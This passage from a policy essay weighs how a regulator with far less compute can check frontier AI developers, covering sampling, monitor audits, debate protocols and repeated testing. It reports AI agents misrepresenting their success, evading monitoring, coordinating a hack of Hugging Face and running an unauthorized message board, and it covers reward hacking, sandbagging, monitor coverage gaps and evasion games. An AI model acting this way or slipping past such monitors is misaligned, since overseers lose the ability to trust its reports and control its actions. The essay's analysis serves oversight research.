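| Conditions | What happens to the ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people almost completely, and the developer spends more per employee | Widens toward the ratio of budgets | 10 to 402 |
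| Both sides spend the same per employee and have the same s | Holds | Stays at 10 |
| The developer is at its cap and the agency is still below its own | Narrows as prices fall | 33 to 10 |
| Better models reduce s, and the agency can't afford enough AI labor | Widens again | 10 to 83 |
| Both are at their caps, and the agency's s is half the developer's | Narrows below the ratio of staff | 10 to 5 |

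The difference is harder to close, because an agency has to add more person-days than the developer does. It does so in only one of the five examples, where the developer is already at its cap, and the difference shrinks only from 4,850 person-days to 4,500. The difference grows in the other four, because a developer that starts with ten times the staff gains more person-days from almost any improvement that both sides share.

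The ratio will probably widen over the next few years, since developers spend far more per employee and s appears to be falling. A stable limit on how much AI labor people can use would favor the agency, but only if it had the money to reach its own limit. Developers don't seem to have reached theirs, because the median researcher's spending at OpenAI rose 62 percent between September and October, and a company has no reason to keep buying more AI labor if its people can't use it.

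That inference may not hold. OpenAI says more expensive models and changes in how its agents work account for some of the increase. METR also lists reasons why more code at Anthropic might not mean more useful research: AI may write longer code for the same purpose, agents may produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and researchers may just enjoy using them. Developers could already be past the point where more tokens help.

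The price of $100 per person-day is probably much too low for now. OpenAI's survey suggested that agents add about two-thirds of a person's work per researcher, and the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, so a person-day of AI labor costs $3,600. At that price, the ratio in the example with s at 0 is about 16, not 167. The larger figures are better read as a warning of what could happen if prices fall than as an estimate of today's gap.

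However, the model assumes that both sides pay the same price and use the same AI. A developer that pays a third of the list price would get 72,000 person-days for its $2.4 million, which raises the ratio from 167 to 487. The developer also gets newer AI systems before the regulator does.

Adding L and M also assumes that the thousandth person-day of AI labor is worth as much as the first, which wasn't true in METR's NanoGPT test. Diminishing returns affect the side that uses more AI labor more, so the model overstates the developer's lead on such problems. METR notes that people helped by agents might outperform either working alone, in which case adding L and M would understate what both sides can do. It also cites evidence of people doing worse with AI than without it.

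The value of s is not fixed either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in 2024 models could reproduce the results of about 20 percent of the published papers in a benchmark, and that they had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Organizations can also lower s, for example by writing tests that a computer can score or by letting junior staff approve routine results. An agency that cut s from 0.2 to 0.1 would double its cap without hiring anyone, although at $100 per person-day it would need $90,000 of inference a day to reach the new cap.

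## When checking costs less than producing

An agency can sometimes judge a developer's work while doing far less work itself. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but anyone who has the factors can check them almost instantly by multiplying them. A developer's lead in inference matters much less when the work needed to check a claim, called the verification cost, is a tiny fraction of the work needed to produce it.

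An agency needs to know how the cost of a check grows. Checking a proof or demonstration costs the same whether the developer spent $1,000 or $1 million producing it. The cost of random sampling depends mostly on how confident the agency wants to be. The cost of watching everything a developer's agents do grows as fast as their activity, which at OpenAI has been doubling about once a month.

### Claims that come with their evidence

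Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wrote one of the main theorems of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A reader who doubts the theorem can run the checker instead of working through the argument. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. An agency might one day receive a proof that containment software never lets data out, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem.

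A working exploit is a more practical example. An agent may use 50 million tokens to find a way into a network, but an agency given the resulting program can run it on a copy of the network and see within minutes whether it works. The same goes for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A claim that no such exploit or prompt exists is much harder to check, because it doesn't come with anything the agency can test.

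### Random sampling

Suppose a developer's agents have produced a million session records, and an agency wants to know whether agents break some rule. If a share p of the records contains a breach, one random record is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find at least one breach with confidence c, the agency needs that probability to be no more than 1 − c. Solving for n gives:

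n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The table uses 95 percent confidence and assumes, as before, that a record holds a million tokens of new text, which GPT-5.6 Terra can read for $2.

| Share of records with a breach | Records to read | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | $300 |
| 1% | 299 | $600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $6,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $60,000 |

A handy approximation is three divided by p. Raising the confidence to 99 percent costs only about half as much again.

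The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a small agency can keep up with a developer of any size in this kind of check. The agency needs 299 records whether the developer has a million or a billion, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents in the United States as in Portugal.

Some real breach rates are high enough for random sampling to work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents for actual work. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them, for example by claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one they couldn't convert. They evaded monitoring in about another 2 percent. An agency that drew 149 such sessions at random would probably find at least one example of each.

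### Where sampling fails

A clean sample supports a claim about the rate of breaches, not their number. If 299 random records are all clean, the agency can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of records contain a breach. A set of a million records could still contain almost 10,000 breaches.

If the agency cares about the number of breaches rather than the rate, its costs again grow with the number of records the developer produces. To rule out as many as 100 breaches among N records, it has to read about 3N/100 of them, or 30,000 out of a million and 300,000 out of ten million. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single breach, it has to read 95 percent of the records. Stopping a test early saves a lot on ordinary benchmarks but doesn't help with an event this rare. Knowing where to look helps more. If a breach could only have happened in the 10,000 sessions where an agent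 had internet access, the agency could read all of those for $20,000. But it would then be relying on its guess about where breaches can happen and on the developer's records of which sessions had access.

The formula also assumes that the agency draws the records itself from a complete list. If the developer picks them, 299 clean records are not evidence that the rest are clean. An agency can guard against later tampering by having the developer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole log before the agency announces which records it wants. Altering a record would then change the fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal sessions that were never logged.

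Developers can game a test without hiding anything. Suppose a rule requires a model to answer at least 70 percent of questions correctly in English and in Welsh. One model scores 95 percent in English and 50 in Welsh, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each question to one of them at random scores 72.5 percent in both languages and passes without improving either model. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove when a regulator can prevent this. They consider rules under which a developer pays to enter the market and earns the money back only if its test results are good enough, so that a developer that knows its model is bad stays out. Such a rule can keep out every bad developer and admit every good one only if any random mixture of failing results also counts as failing (along with a technical condition about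 boundaries). A minimum overall average meets this requirement, but a minimum for every group usually doesn't, and neither does a checklist of separate requirements. A regulator can fix the problem by failing the mixtures too, but then it turns away some developers that comply.

If a model reading the records spots three-quarters of breaches, the agency needs to sample 398 records instead of 299, which adds little work. But if the model can't recognize a certain kind of breach, no sample is large enough to find it, and reading the same record twice with the same model helps little.

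This problem may be getting worse. Reviewers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

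### Monitoring everything, or auditing the monitor

If sampling misses rare events, one alternative is to read everything. OpenAI now does something close to this for its riskiest work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing power and look at the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its Astra models with tools.

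OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total is unknown. The earlier estimate of what researchers use gives an idea of the scale. At October's rate, 1,000 OpenAI researchers use $600 million of inference a year at list price. Repeating the monitoring of all of it, at 20 percent, would cost a regulator $120 million for this one developer, which is a third more than AISI's whole budget and twelve times the most that CAISI can receive. At mid-August's rate, about two months earlier, it would have cost $30 million, or a third of AISI's budget.

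These figures are rough because overhead may differ between ordinary coding agents and training runs. An agency also needs access as well as money, because the detectors work on the model's internal activity, which the agency can see only if it runs the model itself or works inside the developer's systems. If a developer doubles its activity, the cost of monitoring it also doubles, whatever the percentage overhead.

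An agency can instead check whether the developer's monitor works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that an evaluator working inside a developer could test, including that monitors cover all internal uses of agents, that they would detect agents operating without authorization, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

An agency could check a monitor's coverage by drawing 299 agent runs at random from the records the developer keeps for allocating chips and looking each one up in the monitor's log. If all of them appear there, the monitor probably covers at least 99 percent of runs. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates by outside evaluators that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor 99.2 percent of the traffic from internal Codex agents but only 75 to 94 percent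 of the agentic traffic from its strongest models. If 99.2 percent of runs had been covered, a sample of 299 would have included at least one unmonitored run about nine times out of ten.

The agency can test detection by planting attacks. By the same formula, if the monitor catches all 59 of 59 planted attacks, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the monitor catches at least 95 percent of similar attacks. The agency could also time the response to check whether a developer meets its stated targets. OpenAI, for example, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

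Testing a monitor on known attacks may not show how well it catches different ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company tests its monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to defeat the system. According to IT Brief UK, the company still can't confidently measure how many real problems the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. Monitors are even harder to trust because developers often build them from their own models, which may share the blind spots of the agents they monitor.

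Outsiders have carried out such audits with only one or two people. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks at OpenAI with access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts. They interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had put one researcher on a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. He found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. Two people working for three weeks is 30 working days. An agency that audited five developers every quarter on that scale would need 600 working days a year, or fewer than three full-time staff.

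The regulator would need to repeat the audits because monitors change. OpenAI told Rein and Kaufman's organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but Constantin reports that the organizations had not evaluated the fixes.

Investigating an incident costs far more. In July, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, over several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on inference and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without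 permission. Reading the transcripts once, at $2 each, would have cost $2,600. Working out who did what, and why, cost about 150 times as much. CAISI's maximum annual budget would cover 25 such investigations.

### How a weak checker can judge a stronger party

Computer scientists have studied the general version of this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks questions that a liar couldn't reliably answer.

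Suppose Ana is color-blind and has two balls that look identical to her, but Ben tells her they are different colors. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Ben again and asks whether she did. He can always tell if the colors differ, but otherwise he has to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten correct answers, Ana can be nearly certain that the colors differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

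This works for more than colored balls. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recount, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomically long time. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode certain solutions so that the verifier has a real chance of catching an error by reading just three random bits. Later work on delegated computing, where a weak computer hands a job to a strong but untrusted one, also reduced the prover's effort.

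But these results require a mathematically precise task. Whether a contract is fair or an agent's behavior is acceptable depends on human judgment, which a proof can only represent as a black box that returns answers without the reasoning behind them. The main theorems are false once the computation can query such a black box.

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way around this. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out exactly where the other went wrong. In a dispute over a long piece of code, for instance, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up.

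The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it left open whether a real AI system would have enough to argue for the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras fixed this with doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If a computation takes T steps, either debater can argue honestly in time proportional to about T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is, so a person could approve a 500-page contract after judging a few sentences.

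The main assumption is that a debater can write out its whole argument in steps that a careful person could judge. An AI system may reach many of its correct answers without such an argument.

Debate has another drawback for an agency short of compute. Judging takes little compute, but the opposing debater needs about as much as the first. If a developer's AI argues that a model is safe and the agency's AI argues that it isn't, the agency needs roughly as much inference as the developer uses for its side. Debate reduces the need for expert judgment, which is scarce at agencies, but it doesn't remove the compute asymmetry. A developer could pay for both debaters, but then the agency would have to trust that the second one is really trying to win.

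Writing out every step also takes a lot of compute. A debater could use less by breaking its claim into a few smaller claims and then breaking down only the one in dispute. But a dishonest debater can break a claim down so that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two big primes. A standard test quickly shows that the claim is false. But the debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but showing which one means finding a factor, which may be practically impossible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A developer that says its model has no dangerous behavior in any of 10,000 situations could put an agency in the same position, even if the developer meant no harm.

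*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that changes the second debater's job. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that claim down further. A person judges the claim reached at the last step. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she receives it only if she gets the direction of the error right. If one of a hundred claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true, and Alice can't expect to gain a reward by challenging any of them.

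The guarantee requires that Alice can answer the smaller questions herself and that her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make only small changes to the conclusion. If each claim's answer changes with probability ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such changes. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies favor it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrects.

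The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. That is the safer mistake for a regulator, but it could be common. Many safety arguments depend on every one of their claims. If an argument has ten claims and the model is safe only if all of them hold, its ρ is 10, and the protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims. A developer would do better with an argument that has several independent reasons, most of which could fail without changing the conclusion.

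Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. The factor is 128 when q is 2 and about 164,000 when q is 5. These are worst-case bounds, and real systems might need much less, but the side with the smaller budget can't rely on that.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful and both with good reason to compete. It returns to a single prover and asks when one can be enough. One case is a robust result, which stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The prover first commits to all the answers, and the verifier then spot-checks about 1/ε of them, or a few times that. If a conclusion holds even if 1 percent of its answers are wrong, a hundred or so checks may be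 enough, which is close to what the sampling formula gives. If it depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all under any protocol.

Cryptographers can prove precise mathematical statements without revealing the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that debate can't in general do the same for a developer's claims to an agency when those claims depend on a black box and the honest opponent has only realistic computing power. The opponent and the judge may cooperate, so a protocol would have to protect the evidence from both of them together. An agency that wants guarantees from debate will therefore have to see some trade secrets.

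### Tests with weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker AI system catches a stronger one, which theorems about ideal debaters don't establish. They used four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. The researchers had many pairs of models play each other and gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then compared these with the model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

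"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that skill at each game stays flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, the paper uses the fitted lines to estimate how often a Guard (the overseer) would succeed against a Houdini (the model trying to evade oversight) rated 400 points higher in general ability.

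| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

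Debate has the best result, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other figures are close to the 9 percent that a 400-point Elo gap implies. They also assume the best use of intermediate overseers, where a weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

The trends are more encouraging for debate than that single number. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the attacker gained more from general ability than the defender did. But stronger attackers won mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker attackers.

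These games measure a gap in ability, but an agency's main disadvantage is its smaller budget. An agency that rents the same model the developer uses has no gap in ability, though it faces one when the developer's agents run on a model that isn't for sale yet. The games were also simple, the models are now old, and the Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive would make a more realistic test.

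Later tests used the kind of reading that agencies do, and the results were better. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models audited the logs of AI agents. The auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended, but they missed some subtle cases. They also caught 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does badly, though the researchers had made up all of those cases.

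There were also about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a person needs half a day to settle each one, as in the earlier example of code scanning, those 5,000 alarms would keep ten people busy for a year. The auditing itself would cost far less than their labor. The auditors can also make mistakes that people don't notice. METR handed much of its Hugging Face analysis to AI agents, which it describes in its own report as often unreliable.

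### Which questions have cheap checks

| Question | How to check | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do what this demonstration shows? | Repeat the demonstration | Fixed, and usually small |
| Do more than 1 in 1,000 agent sessions break a rule? | Read about 3,000 random sessions | The confidence wanted |
| Does the developer's monitor cover its agents? | Look up random runs in the monitor's log | The confidence wanted |
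| Does the monitor catch known kinds of attack? | Plant some | The confidence wanted |
| Did a certain breach ever happen? | Read nearly everything | The developer's activity |
| What happened in this incident? | Reconstruct it | The size of the incident |
| Is this safety argument sound? | Expert review or debate | How much depends on each claim |
| Does the model lack a dangerous capability? | Try every plausible way to bring it out | No natural limit |

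Governments have tended to do the expensive checks themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes for high-risk products and services. Public bodies were more involved where compliance was costly to verify, the information was sensitive, and the risks were uncertain or could harm outsiders. In aviation, they design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, they leave most of this work to private auditors and check the auditors. By this logic, an AI agency should itself run the safety tests that need access to a model's internals, and supervise private firms that audit a company's management and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their comparison doesn't measure how well the auditing works in other industries.

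Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the hardest case, because a larger token budget can reveal a capability that a test missed, and a different prompt or better tools might too. Sampling doesn't help, because there is no complete list of methods to sample from. Even after paying for a thousand failed attempts, an agency can't be sure that an attacker won't find a method it overlooked.

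Even a developer with far more compute than its regulator may be unable to tell whether its model has a dangerous capability. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, according to The Next Web. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools without waiting for proof either way. An agency could likewise require safeguards whenever nobody can show that a capability is absent. It would then have to check that the safeguards work, which often takes less compute than determining whether the model has the capability.

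## How developers' automation adds to the regulator's workload

A developer that spends more on AI labor can file more reports, change its models more often and attempt a required test more times. All of this makes work for the agency, so cheaper tokens can increase its workload as well as its capacity.

### Who reads the cheap reports

O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* they agree that automation weakens a common argument for delaying regulation, the cost of compliance. They cite California's estimate that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with the state's consumer privacy law. If AI agents do most of the testing and paperwork, developers can reach the same level of safety for less money.

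O'Keefe and Frazier propose laws that take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that could help a novice make a pathogen. It would start one month after the US commerce secretary finds that an automated system can identify which models the law covers. The system would have to miss at most 1 percent of the covered models and wrongly flag at most 1 percent of the others, and evaluating a model could cost at most $10,000. Small developers could then afford to comply. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before a system that can identify them.

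The $10,000 limit protects developers but not the agency, because the system would also have to write a summary for people to review, and the proposal doesn't limit what that review costs. To handle this, O'Keefe and Frazier say regulators should automate too. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they note that companies often file inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to act on it. Agents might well make filings more accurate, since they can update a report whenever the facts change, but each update would give the agency another document to process.

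The cost of writing reports has so far discouraged developers from filing unnecessary ones. If automation makes reporting almost free, and failing to report an incident risks a fine, developers will tend to report everything, however trivial. Suppose five developers each go from sending 12 incident notices a year to sending 1,200. At a dollar per notice, an AI agent can read all 6,000 for $6,000. But if one in ten needs half a day of an expert's time, the regulator needs 300 working days a year for follow-up instead of three. A smaller share would need an expert if most of the new notices were trivial, but the regulator would still have to work out which ones it could ignore.

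### Courts, patent offices and curl

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11 percent of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that their share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 27,370 such suits in 2023, 41,490 in 2025, and another 29,323 by May 2026. The increase came mostly in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as consumer credit disputes, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. When Shah and Levy ran a detector of AI-written text on a sample of complaints, it flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

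Only Congress can add federal judges, and these cases aren't finishing any faster. Their total paperwork has also grown. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries that these cases generated in their first 180 days. By the spring of 2025, the total per court was 158 percent above its average before capable AI models were available.

AI probably explains a good part of the increase, though none of this proves it. Everyone got the models at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that rising consumer debt and defaults could also have brought more people to court. A second analysis, *The New Pro Se*, covers about 2.8 million filings and finds a similar increase after adjusting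 for earlier trends and other factors.

Patent offices have had a more mixed experience. In Australia, inventors without attorneys filed 2,563 provisional applications in the first ten months of 2025, compared with an average of 934 over the previous five years. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) finds no plausible explanation except generative AI. But a provisional application costs only A$100 and mainly holds an inventor's place in line for a year. The office doesn't examine the substance of provisional applications, according to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), so most of its work comes only if the inventor later files a full application. Full applications fell by about a tenth over the same ten months.

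The US patent office received about 475,000 new applications in the 2025 fiscal year, only 2 percent more than the year before, according to testimony by its director, Squires (2026). Its backlog fell from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to about 777,000 in April 2026. By then, examiners were processing applications faster than new ones arrived for the first time in nearly a decade (USPTO 2026). Squires gives some of the credit to AI tools for examiners (Zuhn 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a falling backlog is what O'Keefe and Frazier would hope to see when the reviewing body automates too.

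In 2025, AI-written reports of security flaws overwhelmed the small team that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that is part of most phones and computers. Fewer than 5 percent of reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the junk reports soon stopped. By April, though, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent were real, according to *High-Quality Chaos* by curl's founder, Stenberg (2026). On those figures, the maintainers were confirming vulnerabilities at least six times as fast as in 2025.

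Better reports made more work, because a maintainer can close a false report after disproving it but has to deal with the flaw in a true one. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists the tasks that follow: judging how serious the flaw is, writing a fix, finding out when the flaw entered the code, writing a public advisory, and corresponding with the person who found it. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month, despite a rule that they respond to some critical ones within 72 hours. Reports resumed in August, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 fixes for the October release, including one for a high-severity flaw. An agency that receives incident reports about frontier models couldn't safely stop accepting them for a month.

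Other fields still receive low-quality submissions. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay for reports of security flaws, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 54 percent more complaints in 2025, partly because AI tools referred people to it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Its inquiries rose by only 19 percent, so they fell from about 18 per hundred complaints to 14.

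Individual submissions can also get longer. Australia's workplace tribunal estimates that its workload has grown by 70 percent in three years. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* attributes part of the growth to claims that are longer, more complex and sometimes inaccurate.

A reviewer's workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the staff time each one takes. If the number of submissions grows by a factor of g, the time per submission must fall by the same factor to keep the workload constant.

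| Reviewer | Growth in submissions | Cut in staff time per submission needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| US patent office, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| US federal courts, suits without lawyers, 2023 to 2025 | 52% | 34% |
| European Ombudsman, 2024 to 2025 | 54% | 35% |
| curl, 2024 to May 2026 | 300–400% | 75–80% |

Many of these submissions came from people who wouldn't otherwise have filed, whereas an AI agency deals with the same few developers every year. A better comparison is a single organization or person who starts filing much more. The US National Institutes of Health found that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 grant applications each in a single round, and responded by limiting each researcher to six a year (NIH, 2025). One determined applicant can therefore strain a reviewer. A frontier developer has less reason to do this deliberately, since it gains nothing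 from most of its filings, but caution about fines could also lead it to file more.

### More versions to inspect

A report also goes out of date sooner when the model it describes keeps changing. Models for sale have to stay fairly stable because customers build products on them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies have much more freedom with models they use only internally. They can train a model further on their own code, connect it to new tools, or copy it into several variants that they develop separately. A model can also pass gradually from an experiment into everyday use, so there may be no release at which an agency could inspect it.

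Kwon and Casper reviewed the main laws and proposals as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Each developer sets its own criteria for which modifications are big enough to disclose between summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, and it mentions new tools and more inference compute as possible causes, but developers again judge what is material. If a company assessed a model in January and adjusted it every day in February, the model might be substantially different by March even though no single adjustment was big enough to report. In California and New York, the regulator would then receive a summary without the test data behind it.

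A developer that kept five variants of a model and updated each one weekly would produce 65 versions a quarter. If an agency put every version through a hacking test of 475 runs, like the one AISI used in July, it would spend about $309,000 a quarter at $10 a run. If every run used its full 50 million tokens at Terra's prices, the tests would cost $4.6 million a quarter and use up CAISI's maximum annual budget in less than seven months. Most weekly updates wouldn't justify a new test, but only the developer knows what changed in each one.

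The time a review takes matters as well as its price. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that an AI system is likely to have changed by the time people finish assessing it. If important changes happen at random, r times a day on average, the chance that none happens during a review of T days is e^(−rT).

| Average rate of important changes | Chance the model is still the same after a 30-day review | After a 3-day review |
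|---|---|---|
| One a month | 37% | 90% |
| One a week | 1% | 65% |

An agency that shortens its reviews from 30 days to three is better off even if the developer makes important changes four times as often. It is worse off only if the changes speed up by more than the reviews do. AI labor can shorten the testing and reading, but people still have to agree on the findings and decide what to do about them, which sets a minimum length for a review.

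Kwon and Casper suggest choosing which models to inspect based on what they do, such as whether the company relies on a model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems, but regulators can't easily verify what a company tells them. A limit on the total inference compute a model may use before inspection would be easier to verify, though compute use might not match risk. Since developers already meter inference, regulators could at least use such a limit to pick out the few variants that handle most of the work. Another suggestion is to inspect a model whenever its test results cross some threshold, but companies might then train their models to pass the tests.

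### Trying until something passes

A developer can get a misleading pass without training on the test, simply by taking it often enough. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model with probability q, and a developer tests k versions of a model, all of them dangerous. If the test's errors are independent, the formula for repeated agent runs also gives the chance that at least one version passes:

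1 − (1 − q)^k

The table uses the 1 percent error rate and the $10,000 price from O'Keefe and Frazier's example.

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one wrongly passes | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 10 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 65 | 48% | $650,000 |
| 100 | 63% | $1 million |
| 300 | 95% | $3 million |

If a test errs 1 percent of the time, a developer needs only about 300 attempts to be confident of getting an error. The arithmetic is the same as for random sampling, but here it puts the agency at a disadvantage. At October's rate, 1,000 OpenAI researchers use $3 million of inference in just over a day.

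Versions of the same model are usually similar, so a test that catches one will probably catch most of the others, and 100 versions might amount to only a handful of independent attempts to pass. But a developer that learns why a version failed can choose its next attempt better than at random.

Automated compliance checks can produce false passes without anyone being dishonest. Marino and Lane propose software that automatically keeps an AI system in line with the law. An Inspector checks for violations and a Mechanic tries to fix them, taking turns until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. Suppose each repair has a 10 percent chance of fixing a fault, regardless of earlier attempts, and the Inspector is wrong 1 percent of the time, whether or not the fault is fixed. In any round, the chance of a correct pass is 9.9 percent and the chance of a false one is 0.9 percent, so one pass in 12 is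 false. If each repair has only a 1 percent chance of working, half of all passes are false. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when the fault is harder to fix. Marino and Lane recognize that false passes are especially harmful and want an Inspector that produces very few.

If an agency uses a commercial model to look for problems in safety reports, a developer can rent the same model and have its own agents revise a draft until the model no longer flags anything. The revisions might fix real gaps in the argument or only remove the wording that triggered the flags, and the agency would find it hard to tell which.

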